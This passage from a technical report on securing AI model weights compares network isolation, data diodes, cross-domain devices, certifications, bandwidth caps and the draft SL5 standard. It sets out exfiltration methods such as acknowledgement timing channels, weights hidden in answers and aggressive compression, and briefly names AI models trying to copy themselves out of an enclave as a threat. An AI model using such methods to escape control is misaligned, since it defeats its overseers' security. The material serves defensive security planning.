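| Staff access | Office and gateway | The same questions and answers | Staff log in; no route continues to the weight zone |
| Administration | Management zone, weight zone and gateway | Restarts, new software, screen images | Its own switch, with no office or internet connection |
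| Imports | Outside supplier and weight zone | New weights and patches on a drive | Two people check the drive on a separate machine first |

ANSSI describes the IEC scale as running from opportunistic attackers through criminals to states, so IEC SL3 is a sensible target for the weight zone. IEC 62443 groups its requirements under seven headings, and an owner may set a separate target for each: authentication, control of use, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability. The company could choose 3 for the first six and 1 for availability, since staff can manage without the model for a day. The gateway and management zones need the same high targets, because an intruder who controls either one is one step from reaching the weights.

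The existing cluster falls well short of this. To reach IEC SL3 on restricted data flow, the company has to buy a second switch for the weight zone and a third for management. The weight servers can no longer rely on office machines for time, address lookups or password checks. An administrator must be able to cut the inference and administration conduits at once, and the GPU servers should keep running afterward. If the gateway crashes, traffic must stop and not take another route.

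Suppose the installer runs out of ports on the management switch and plugs one server's baseboard controller into the office switch. The target is still IEC SL3 and the equipment is still capable of it, but the achieved level is much lower because the office network now has a path that bypasses the gateway. The zone drawing would not show this connection, so a buyer who receives one should compare it with the actual cabling.

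The exercise is useful even for a company that never seeks certification, because someone has to list every connection and is less likely to leave out the management network.

### Where the standards fit weights badly

People wrote these standards mainly to keep machinery running safely, and several of their assumptions fail for a file that must stay secret.

ANSSI's classification counts only availability and integrity, though it allows particular industries to add confidentiality. If the example cluster stopped for a week, or gave wrong answers to office staff, the harm to people, the environment and the national economy would probably be minor. The cluster would therefore fall into class 1, even if its model had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A company could correct this by adding confidentiality and a scale for its own losses, but then it would be using its own scheme and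 should say so.

The other schemes also cover secrecy to some extent. Data confidentiality is one of the seven headings in IEC 62443, and the US nuclear rule, as quoted in the first edition of the NRC's Guide 5.71, covers attacks on the "integrity or confidentiality of data or software". But the rule is about the systems that keep a reactor safe, and the guide's one-way links are meant to protect those systems.

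#### One-way links that point the wrong way

One-way links at nuclear plants point outward so that readings can leave but commands cannot enter. ANSSI recommends the same direction. For a weight store, an outward link would stop remote intruders from entering through it, but the weights could still leave. An insider, or malware that arrived on a drive, could send a terabyte through a 1-gigabit-per-second link in about 2.2 hours.

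A link that only lets data in would suit the store better. NIST's general catalogue covers this use in a control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(7) One-Way Flow Mechanisms*. The control requires hardware that enforces one-way flow, and its guidance describes using it to block exports from a more sensitive system while allowing imports. This could work for an archive of weights, but not for inference servers, which have to send answers out. A vendor that advertises a "one-way link, as used in nuclear plants" should therefore state which way data flows through it and which copies of the weights are behind it.

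#### Permitted traffic can still carry the weights

Default denial checks the source, destination and type of traffic, so it would miss pieces of the weight files leaving the gateway disguised as answers.

Traffic volume would be a better warning. If 200 employees each receive 50 four-kilobyte answers a day, the cluster sends out 40 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take 25,000 days, or about 68 years. A thief who wanted the weights within a month would have to send more than 800 times the normal amount. The segmentation and boundary requirements in part 3-3 set no limit on volume, so the weights could still leave through an approved conduit even if the zone met those requirements at IEC SL4. The company would have to add a bandwidth cap.

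#### Recovery and spare copies

A plant operator can repair and restart a damaged system. ANSSI's measures therefore emphasise recovering from an attack in classes 1 and 2 and surviving one in classes 3 and 4, but neither approach can undo a theft of model weights.

A spare controller can keep a factory running if the first one breaks, though ANSSI warns that a cyberattack may hit both if they share a flaw. But every spare copy of model weights gives a thief another target, so the operator of a weight store should probably keep fewer copies and accept more downtime than a power station would. Accepting downtime also makes fail close an easier choice, because shutting the boundary of an inference service costs money but does not endanger anyone.

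### IEC SL4 and RAND SL4 are unrelated

The IEC and RAND scales are easy to confuse because both use the abbreviation "SL" and grade protection by the type of attacker. SL4 is the highest of four levels on the IEC scale and the fourth of five on RAND's. IEC describes the SL4 attacker only in general terms, such as "extended resources", while RAND gives figures for the attacker's staff, time and budget.

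An IEC security level can apply to a single zone, conduit or product, while a RAND level covers everything that protects the weights, including staff and suppliers. Installing a switch with IEC SL4 capability therefore does not justify an AI company's claim to RAND SL4, because the switch does not protect against a bribed administrator or a forgotten copy on a laptop. The lower levels cannot be converted from one scale to the other either.

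ANSSI's class 4 describes how much harm an attack could do, and the NRC's level 4 describes a position in a plant's network, which adds to the confusion. A buyer who reads "level 4 isolation" in a brochure should ask which scale it uses. If it uses IEC 62443, the buyer should also ask which zone the level applies to and whether it is a target, a capability or an assessed result.

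## Data diodes, cross-domain devices and classified networks

Defence and intelligence agencies separate networks to keep secrets, so their methods suit model weights better than industrial methods do. The US government has one network for unclassified military work (NIPRNet), another for material up to Secret (SIPRNet) and another for Top Secret intelligence (JWICS). *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department briefing, calls each of these a security domain. Each domain has one level of secrecy, one security policy and one administering authority.

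People often need to move data between domains, and many have used disks and USB drives. The Agent.btz malware of 2008 entered through a USB drive. Adam gives fewer leaks and infections from removable media as one reason to install a purpose-built connection instead. So a department with long experience of air gaps appears to think a controlled connection can be safer than hand-carried drives for frequent transfers.

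### How a data diode enforces one direction

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two strands of glass, one for each direction. The device at each end has a laser for sending and a light detector for receiving. An optical data diode has only one strand, with a laser on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side. Even an intruder with full administrator rights on both machines cannot send data backward through it, because the receiving side has no laser.

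Normal network equipment shuts a link down when it receives no light, so engineers must either disable that check or shine a dummy light source on the sender's detector.

Some products sold as diodes enforce the direction in software. The German companies genua and infodas offer versions that rely on a very small operating system. That system may be well built, but a flaw in it could let data flow backwards, which can't happen in a diode that has no laser for sending data back. A buyer can ask the seller which part an intruder would have to replace by hand to reverse the flow. If there is no such part, the separation is logical.

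#### Why both sides need a proxy

Most network software fails over a one-way link. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, starts with an exchange of three messages and then requires the receiver to acknowledge what arrives. The sender never gets a reply across a diode, so it times out.

The usual remedy is a proxy on each side, a computer that stands in for the missing partner:

1. The source opens a normal TCP connection to the sending proxy, which acknowledges the data as if it were the destination.
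2. The sending proxy removes the protocol, cuts the content into numbered packets and sends them through the diode without expecting an answer.
3. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order, checks them for errors and opens a new connection to the real destination.

Owl Cyber Defense, which sells this equipment, describes this arrangement in *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* as ending the protocol on one side and resuming it on the other.

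The source's acknowledgement now means only that the sending proxy has the data. If a packet goes missing in the diode, the sending side never finds out. When each of *N* packets has a small chance *p* of getting lost, the chance that the whole file arrives is

(1 − *p*)*ᴺ* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

One terabyte of weights in 1,000-byte packets is a billion packets. With a loss rate of one in a billion, the file arrives complete 37% of the time. If the sending proxy transmits every packet twice, the transfer runs at half the speed, but the file almost always arrives complete, because the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a billion billion if losses are independent. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when the receiving proxy falls behind, so designers space the copies apart or use error-correcting codes.

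The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump lets a limited flow of acknowledgements return to the sender. This makes transfers more reliable but also gives an intruder a way to signal. Malware on the receiving side can delay some acknowledgements and not others, and an accomplice on the sending side can read the delays as ones and zeros. At 1,000 acknowledgements a second, each carrying one bit, this would leak 1 kilobit per second, which is far too slow for large weights but enough for an encryption key. The Pump randomises the timing of acknowledgements to make this harder. A buyer should still ask whether a "one-way" product returns acknowledgements.

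#### What a diode leaves open

An inward diode doesn't filter what comes in. An attacker can put hostile code in a software patch, or build a malformed file that takes over the receiving proxy. The code can't send data back through the diode, but it can still corrupt the weights or copy itself onto a drive that someone later carries out.

Training data is a harder problem because the attack may not be code. Documents from the internet can contain text written to make a model misbehave. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires operators to hold outside data in a separate staging area until software and a person have checked it, but it states that current checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

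A data diode that points outward does nothing to keep weights in, and it can be very fast. In 2019 an American company demonstrated a one-way fibre link using ordinary 100-gigabit parts. A link like that could move a terabyte out in 80 seconds.

An inference service needs questions to come in and answers to go out, so a vendor might install one diode in each direction. The pair forms a two-way link, even though the vendor can truthfully say that diodes guard the boundary. An attacker can send commands through one diode and receive files through the other, provided the proxies accept them. A shared management network can create a path around even a single diode, for example when both proxies report to the same monitoring console.

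### Cross-domain devices and firewalls

A cross-domain device passes only inspected and permitted data between networks of different sensitivity. Engineers usually call it a "cross-domain solution", and some use that term very broadly. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, includes "sneakernet", or carrying a drive over by hand, among the methods that cross-domain transfer solutions can use. A vendor that advertises a cross-domain solution should therefore say what equipment it has installed.

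Adam describes three types:

- A transfer device moves files or messages, in one direction or both, and filters them.
- An access device lets someone on the more secret network use a computer on the less secret one. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down, screen images come back up, and no files cross. Agencies have deployed more of these than any other type.
- A multi-level device stores data with different secrecy labels and shows each user only what they may see.

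An access device would work badly if a vendor used it in reverse, to let office staff view machines inside a weight store, because each screen image would be data leaving the store.

A transfer device takes the content out of incoming network packets, checks it against a list of permitted formats and rebuilds it in a new message instead of forwarding the packets. In the four-server cluster from earlier, such a device could replace the gateway's firewall and accept only plain text of up to 4 kilobytes, addressed to one named office server. A raw piece of a weight file, which the firewall would let through, would fail the format check.

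Inspection also has limits, because a format check can't detect data that an intruder encodes in the wording of ordinary-looking answers. If hidden data made up 1% of the cluster's 40 megabytes of answers a day, sending out a terabyte would take about 6,800 years, but a 32-byte key would fit in one answer.

| | Firewall | Data diode | Cross-domain transfer device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Usually both | One | One or both |
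| What it checks | Source, destination and type of traffic, sometimes content | Nothing, unless its proxies add checks | The content of each file or message |
| What still gets through | Anything its rules allow | Anything going the permitted way | Hostile or secret data in a permitted format |
| Usual testing | Commercial, or a government-approved laboratory | Anything from none to the strictest available | NSA-run programme, then tests on site |

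Adam distinguishes a cross-domain device, which opens connections that are normally closed, from a firewall, which closes connections that are normally open. He says a cross-domain device generally runs on a trusted platform and allows few services through, such as email and file transfer. It is a valuable target because anyone who controls it has a foothold in both networks, and it needs patches and monitoring for as long as it is in use. Developing a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so Adam advises agencies to buy or adapt an existing product.

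### What Raise the Bar asks for

The National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of US classified networks, sets requirements for cross-domain devices in a programme called Raise the Bar. Green Hills Software, a supplier to this market, says the requirements were first published in 2018. In January 2022 the White House ordered agencies with such devices on national security systems to report on their progress toward meeting them.

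NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* calls Raise the Bar a strategy for improving how people design, develop, assess, install and use cross-domain devices. It applies to every such device that protects US classified information and to every one sold for export. The public text is short, and the detailed standards are on Intelink, a government network. Adam's 2024 list gives version 4.1, from July 2022, and says the NSA updates the requirements every year, so a later version probably exists.

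Other sources describe some of the design principles. Owl Cyber Defense says that nothing may bypass the security measures and that developers must build each filtering function independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. NIST's catalogue has a similar control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, which gives the example of two JPEG filters that use code from different vendors. A malicious image that exploits a bug in one filter would probably fail against the other.

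According to Adam, a full laboratory assessment also covers all of a device's features, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. If the maker changes the product, a laboratory tests the changes. A separate assessment takes place where the device will operate or where staff configure it. The Defense Department allows a device onto its classified networks only if it is on the NSA's approved list, and then requires annual re-accreditation.

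A private company can't easily check a vendor's claim to be "Raise the Bar compliant", because it can't read the requirements. It can ask which exact model and version is on the NSA's list, and whether anyone has assessed the installation, since an approved device with badly written filter rules may protect very little.

### What a Common Criteria level certifies

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls, operating systems and data diodes. The vendor first writes a security target, a document that states which parts of the product the evaluation covers, what environment the vendor assumes it will run in and what the vendor claims it does. An approved laboratory tests those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

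The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Evaluators also search for weaknesses, and at higher levels they assume a more capable attacker.

| Level | Official description | Attacker the evaluators assume |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
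| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

"Formally verified" means that the developer described the design mathematically and proved that it has certain properties. This is practical only for very simple products. The Dutch company Fox-IT obtained an EAL7 certificate for its data diode. The company's main claim is that data flows through the diode one way. The certificate covers the one-way hardware but not the proxies, which contain far more code and handle whatever an attacker sends.

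A high evaluation level is of little use if the claims in the security target are weak. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed users were not hostile. The evaluation may have been sound, but it didn't show whether the system could resist hostile users, which a company expecting them would need to know. A certificate also applies to only one version in one configuration, and the laboratory doesn't inspect the buyer's site.

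Many newer certificates don't emphasise an EAL. Evaluators use a protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product, so that vendors can't choose convenient claims. ND iTC, a group of companies, agencies and laboratories, writes requirements for network devices, and its supporting document for one such profile (ND iTC, 2025) uses the 2022 edition of Common Criteria. A buyer who insists on "at least EAL4" could therefore reject a recently tested firewall in favour of an older one with a higher EAL. It is better to read the security target first, starting with its assumptions.

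### Separation by encryption

Agencies also need to connect buildings hundreds of miles apart and can rarely lay a private cable between them. They put an encryptor at each site, with one port facing the protected network and another facing the outside line. Engineers call the unencrypted side red and the encrypted side black. The encryptor encrypts each whole packet, including its internal addresses, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the other encryptor. It also checks that each packet arriving from outside came from its partner and drops any that didn't.

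The telephone company therefore carries data that it can't read or convincingly forge, so the line works like a private wire between the sites. Because both sites have the same secrecy level, policy and administrators, they are one security domain and don't need a cross-domain device between them. Thiergart and colleagues use the same reasoning when they describe a network as "air-gapped from external networks" even though encrypted links join its buildings. Such a network still isn't air-gapped under Shirey's definition, because the links physically connect its sites.

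Within a single campus, an agency may be able to avoid encryption by running the cable through a protected distribution system, which is hardened or alarmed ducting that makes tapping difficult.

#### Certified encryptors and two commercial layers

For classified data, agencies traditionally used Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies individually. General Dynamics Mission Systems, a supplier, advertises them for both data in transit and stored data in its brochure *Compliance with Biden Memorandum*. Curtiss-Wright, which sells an alternative, says in *Enabling Top Secret Data Storage with Two-layer Encryption* that Type 1 devices are slow to develop and expensive.

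That alternative is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), in which an agency encrypts data with one commercial encryptor and then encrypts the result with another. Someone who breaks the outer layer finds only more encrypted data. According to the NSA's FAQ page, "properly configured and layered solutions" can protect classified data adequately, and agency policy makes CSfC the first option to consider.

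Suppose each of two encryption layers has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if both layers use the same encryption library, and it has a 0.5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both fail is about 0.51%, roughly 50 times higher. For this reason the draft SL5 standard calls for two encryptors from different suppliers, following what it calls the NSA's "Rule of Two". It also sets a minimum of Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for testing encryption equipment. A buyer should ask whether two differently branded devices contain the same code.

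Encryption does not hide how much data moves or when, and it does not stop someone from cutting the line. An eavesdropper can also record the traffic and wait for a way to decrypt it. This is a bigger risk for long-lived state secrets than for model weights, which will probably lose most of their value within a few years as better models appear.

Joining two sites also makes the security of each depend on the other. An intruder at the weaker site is already on the red side, so the encryptors will carry the intruder's traffic to the stronger one. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. If the encryptors can't, large transfers would have to go by courier on encrypted drives.

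### The choice between physical and logical in NIST's catalogue

Several separation controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, have blanks for the organisation to fill in, and those entries can matter more than the control's title. NIST groups controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting lists for systems of increasing importance.

SC-7, boundary protection, is in all three baselines. The organisation must monitor and control traffic at its outer boundary and at key points inside, and put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks. It can choose physical or logical separation, and a VLAN satisfies the logical option. An extension, reproduced in STIGViewer's *SC-7(21) Isolation of System Components*, requires the organisation to isolate chosen components using boundary protection, which may be a firewall.

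SC-32, system partitioning, offers the same choice for components inside a system. The organisation decides which components to separate, whether to separate them physically or logically, and in what circumstances. Open Security Architecture's *SC-32 System Partitioning*, which reprints NIST's guidance, lists separate racks in the same room as one physical option, along with separate rooms and separate sites. A cable can still connect two racks, so a vendor can truthfully claim physical partitioning for servers on the same network.

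SC-49 requires hardware to enforce the separation between chosen domains, while SC-50 covers enforcement by software. According to the NIST guidance in Open Security Architecture's *SC-49 Hardware-enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement*, hardware gives "greater strength of mechanism" than software.

CSF Tools' *SC-32* and CSF Tools' *SC-49*, pages on another site that reprints the catalogue, show that neither control belongs to any baseline, including the high one. A vendor can meet the whole high baseline without hardware-enforced separation. A buyer who wants it has to add it by name and fill in the blanks. For the example cluster, the answers could look like this:

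| Control | Answer that permits a shared switch | Answer that requires more |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7 | Public-facing parts are on *logically* separate subnetworks | Public-facing parts are on *physically* separate subnetworks |
| SC-7(21) | A firewall isolates the storage server | A dedicated boundary device isolates the storage and GPU servers, including their management ports |
| SC-32 | Weight servers are in a separate *logical* domain | Weight servers are in a separate *physical* domain, with no switch or management network in common with the office |
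| SC-49 | The organisation does not select it | Hardware enforces separation between the office and the weight servers |

The setup in the right-hand column still isn't an air gap, because the gateway connects the two sides. A buyer should ask for the completed answers, since "we implement SC-7" could be true of either setup.

### Impact Level 6 and ICD 705

The US Defense Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Impact Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. Thiergart and colleagues list FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 as the two frameworks behind it. FedRAMP High is the strictest standard baseline for civilian government cloud services, and CNSSI 1253 sets out which controls from NIST's catalogue apply to national security systems.

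Compared with an ordinary high-baseline cloud, Impact Level 6 mainly adds cleared facilities, cleared staff and dedicated equipment that is physically separate from unclassified systems. Inside that boundary, the department's cloud guide has allowed logical separation between government customers, so a tenant may share a server with another agency while staying physically separate from the public cloud. The department revises the guide, so a contract should name the edition.

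Impact Level 6 also doesn't mean strictly air-gapped, because clouds at that level connect to SIPRNet, which has users around the world. Separation from the internet didn't stop Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst with authorised access, from copying hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks in 2010 and taking them out on a disc.

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies handle some of their most restricted intelligence. The directive and its technical standards cover the construction of walls and doors, intruder alarms, access control, soundproofing and TEMPEST, which refers to measures against leaks by stray electronic signals. These rules address ways that people or radio signals could carry information out, which a network diagram doesn't show. But a SCIF can contain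 a networked computer, so a buyer can't tell how a vendor's servers are connected just from the vendor's statement that they are in one.

A government official normally has to accredit a SCIF before anyone uses it. The draft SL5 standard uses the SCIF construction rules but lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager act as the accrediting authority. A facility could therefore be built as well as a SCIF but be accredited by an employee of the company that built it.

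### Strength and evidence

NIST separates a control's functionality, which includes the strength of its mechanism, from assurance, the measure of confidence that the control works. A missing laser is a stronger barrier to reverse traffic than a firewall rule, because an attacker would have to alter the equipment by hand. A certificate or a site test gives the buyer a reason to believe that either barrier is there and works, but doesn't make it stronger.

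An engineer at the example company could build a crude diode from two fibre converters and a single optical fibre for a few hundred dollars. It would have no certificate, but the company could open it and see that there is no return path, which is good evidence for that one claim. If the company bought a firewall with an EAL4 certificate, the evaluation report would cover much more than anyone could learn by opening the box. But it wouldn't show whether an administrator had since added a rule that lets the storage server reach the internet.

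A buyer of a hosted service often gets neither kind of evidence. If a vendor says that a hardware diode protects its weights, the buyer has a description of a strong mechanism but can't inspect it. A modest firewall that an outside assessor has tested as installed may be safer to rely on, particularly if the vendor won't say which direction the diode lets data flow.

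## Isolation designs written for model weights

The methods described so far come from protecting power plants, factories and state secrets. Three newer designs are specifically for model weights: RAND's measures of 2024, the draft SL5 standard of March 2026, and a data centre that RAND proposed in August 2026. The 2024 measures and the draft standard both rely on the large size of weight files. If the only line out of the store is slow enough, a thief can't get a terabyte through it in a useful time. The proposed data centre gives up much of what an ordinary one can do in return for stronger protection.

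### RAND's storage measures

At SL3, RAND expects a developer to keep weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that run nothing less secure. A developer that rents from a cloud provider should use a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud. Researchers can't make their own copies, and even authorised staff can't read the files directly. They have to work in one of these ways:

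- **Reviewed functions:** Staff can use only functions that the security team has checked. For a public service, text goes in and only the model's output comes out.
- **Limited output:** Staff can run any code they like on the weights, but the machine returns very little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
- **An isolated room:** Staff can do anything with the weights on a computer that has no network connection and no working ports, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage.

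Reviewing functions is hard because one that looks harmless, such as a function that reads one weight at a time, can be run a trillion times. RAND also notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of these arrangements without changes.

RAND's sample figures for limited output are inconsistent. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. A single researcher could then take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is more than 1% of a 1-terabyte model, and 50 could take out 600 gigabytes. A developer should set a total output limit first and divide it among its researchers.

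#### SL4: a separate setup with a slow line out

At SL4, weights may exist only in "protected setups" that are physically separate from the outside world except for a few managed connections. A setup can be one machine or a whole data centre, in which case the developer's offices count as outside. Each connection goes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts little besides requests for inference or training. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, and take out the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, though a more tailored service might.

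Hardware must also limit the combined rate of all outgoing connections. RAND suggests a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, but says more research is needed to set it accurately. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At 4 bytes per token, the limit allows about 400 tokens a second. That is enough to stream answers to perhaps a dozen people at once, but far less than a popular commercial service would need.

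A developer could add more setups, since RAND allows several and applies the limit to each one. But an intruder who took a different twentieth of the weights from each of 20 setups holding the same weights could get a full copy in a year. A buyer whose vendor claims to have a cap should ask whether it applies to each setup or to all of them combined.

#### SL5: an isolated network or a sealed device

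RAND describes two forms of storage for SL5. One is a "completely isolated network", which information rarely leaves, and only after several people have approved it. The information leaves on encrypted media, such as optical discs, that each hold no more than 1% of the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month by all routes combined. RAND expects developers to train models and do some of their research in this network.

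A limit of 50 gigabytes a month is fairly generous for a 1-terabyte model. It allows 600 gigabytes a year, and a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Each level includes the measures below it, so the SL4 cap still applies to network lines, and most of the 50 gigabytes would have to leave on discs. Much of the protection therefore depends on the people who approve the discs.

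Even a "completely isolated" network is allowed external connections if production critically depends on them. A network that uses this exception is not strictly air-gapped.

The alternative is a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Existing HSMs are tamper-resistant devices that banks and certificate authorities use to guard cryptographic keys. RAND's version would hold the whole model and could run or fine-tune it within limits, but could never output the weights. RAND expects all production copies to be in such devices, although in 2024 it knew of none. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels, so a buyer can't use the requirement in a contract as written.

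### How the draft SL5 standard arranges a network

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists a roadmap for developers among the group's other planned products. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. An unofficially hosted copy of the web edition, which the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated in June, is still numbered 0.1.

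Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer whose models do much of its AI research and are therefore worth more inside the company than as a product. Their design excludes any publicly accessible component, so a buyer of a hosted service can't be using a model inside such a network, even if the vendor has built one for its research.

The design has an outer network with no external connections, and inside it one or more weight enclaves, the inner networks that hold the protected weights. All the equipment is in "Red Zones", which are areas built to the rules for intelligence facilities. An experiment would go through them roughly as follows:

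1. A researcher, or an AI model, writes the code on the outer network.
2. Any part that doesn't need direct access to the weights runs there, in a confined environment with few privileges.
3. Code that does need the weights goes through testing, and someone signs it cryptographically. Nobody can write or change code interactively inside an enclave.
4. The signed code runs in the enclave, where the machines refuse anything unsigned.
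5. The results return to the outer network through a managed interface with a hardware cap on outgoing data.
6. If the results are too large for the cap, staff shrink them or carry them out on an encrypted drive.

Each enclave must fit in one facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other. The outer network can extend to other buildings, including offices in a city, through two encryptors in series from different suppliers. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must run through hardened or alarmed ducting even when it is encrypted, a stricter rule than the usual one for intelligence facilities. The design calls for rack shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold in power, although how strong the shielding needs to be is still an open question.

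#### Whether an enclave is air-gapped

The draft describes weight enclaves as "air-gapped subnetworks", but the same passage allows "code deployment and API access" across the boundary. Such an enclave fails both conditions of the strict definition, because a cable connects it to the outer network and software sends requests and responses over that cable.

The term fits the outer network better. It could meet the strict definition if it stays on one site, has no encrypted links to other sites, and receives outside data only when people carry it in by hand.

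The enclave in Thiergart and colleagues' design could be called air-gapped from the internet, because the network around it has no outside connection. A remote attacker would first have to get something or someone into that outer network, which would be a real obstacle. But the threats they list also include insiders, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Many of those insiders work on the outer network, and the models run inside the enclave, so the boundary that matters against them is the one between the enclave and the outer network, which a cable crosses.

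The draft describes its interfaces openly, so its wording is unlikely to mislead anyone who reads the whole document, but the same wording in a vendor's brochure could mislead a buyer. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack. A vendor could therefore quote the draft accurately and advertise "air-gapped weight enclaves" that are each a single rack connected to the next by a slow cable. "A separate subnetwork with a rate-limited connection" would be more accurate, and the buyer could then ask what the rate limit is.

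### When a bandwidth cap protects the weights

A bandwidth cap works even if nobody notices the theft, because an intruder who controls every machine in the enclave still can't send data faster than the line allows. The time needed to send out the weights is

*T* = *S* / (*k* × *R*)

where *S* is the size of the files, *k* is how many times smaller a thief can make them, and *R* is the outgoing rate. For a file of 1 terabyte:

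| Outgoing rate | File as stored | After tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 megabytes per second | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 11.6 days |
| 1.6 kilobytes per second (RAND's 5% a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

A service that sends 1 million tokens a second at 4 bytes each needs 4 megabytes per second for its ordinary answers. Its operator can't set the cap lower without cutting off customers, but at that rate an attacker could steal the whole file in 2.9 days. Tighter encoding helps a little, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 fits into 17 bits. The same answers would then need about 2.1 megabytes per second, and with the cap lowered to match, the theft would take 5.4 days.

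A cap therefore protects the weights only if the output users need over the whole protection period is much smaller than the compressed weights. Suppose the developer wants to protect a 1-terabyte model for one year and assumes the weights can be compressed tenfold. Total output for the year must then stay below 100 gigabytes, or an average of about 800 tokens a second. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it doesn't hold. To reduce output, they suggest measures such as deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, sending totals instead of raw results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

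A cap would be practical for the four-server company described earlier. Its 200 employees receive 40 megabytes of answers a day, or about 1.4 kilobytes per second over eight working hours. The company could run the outgoing line through a converter whose electronics support only 19,200 bits per second, or about 1.9 kilobytes per second. Answers would sometimes queue. A terabyte would take over 16 years to leave, or about 20 months after tenfold compression. An intruder couldn't raise this limit by changing software, as they could with a limit set in a firewall.

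The cap has to cover every route out, including the management network. Keys and other small secrets still get through any usable cap. A cap sized for weights would also do little to stop someone from sending out research ideas. A ten-page description of a training method, about 30 kilobytes, would pass through the company's slow line in 16 seconds. RAND's later work on protecting such ideas identifies 44 ways to attack them.

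### How small a thief could make the files

The value of *k* matters as much as the speed of the line, and it is much less certain. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* advises developers to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per parameter. It also recommends a further margin of at least a factor of ten, partly because a portion of a model may be dangerous on its own.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model. A thief can compress a model further than a company would for everyday use, because the company needs it to work well straight away, while the thief can repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, gave them this extra training and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about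 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits, which Brown and colleagues describe as 16-fold compression. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. When the same training started from random weights, the model scored no better than guessing, so the repaired model's ability came from the compressed files.

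The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether size makes compression harder. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress better. They report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could shrink 160-fold with little change to its weights. But they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not whether the model could still do anything useful. Tenfold compression looks plausible for a model stored at 16 bits, but anything near a hundredfold is unproven.

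Many developers already store their models in compact form. Kimi K3 takes about 4.5 bits per parameter, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make its files only about four times smaller. Anyone setting a cap should therefore start from the number of parameters. A trillion parameters at 1.15 bits each take 144 gigabytes, however large the original file is.

#### Theft through a public service

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft from a large public service would take. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief has broken into the servers remotely and can't bring in a drive. Because the operator inspects outgoing traffic, the thief hides pieces of the weights inside normal answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts, and hidden data makes up at most a tenth of each answer. The time in days is

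*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

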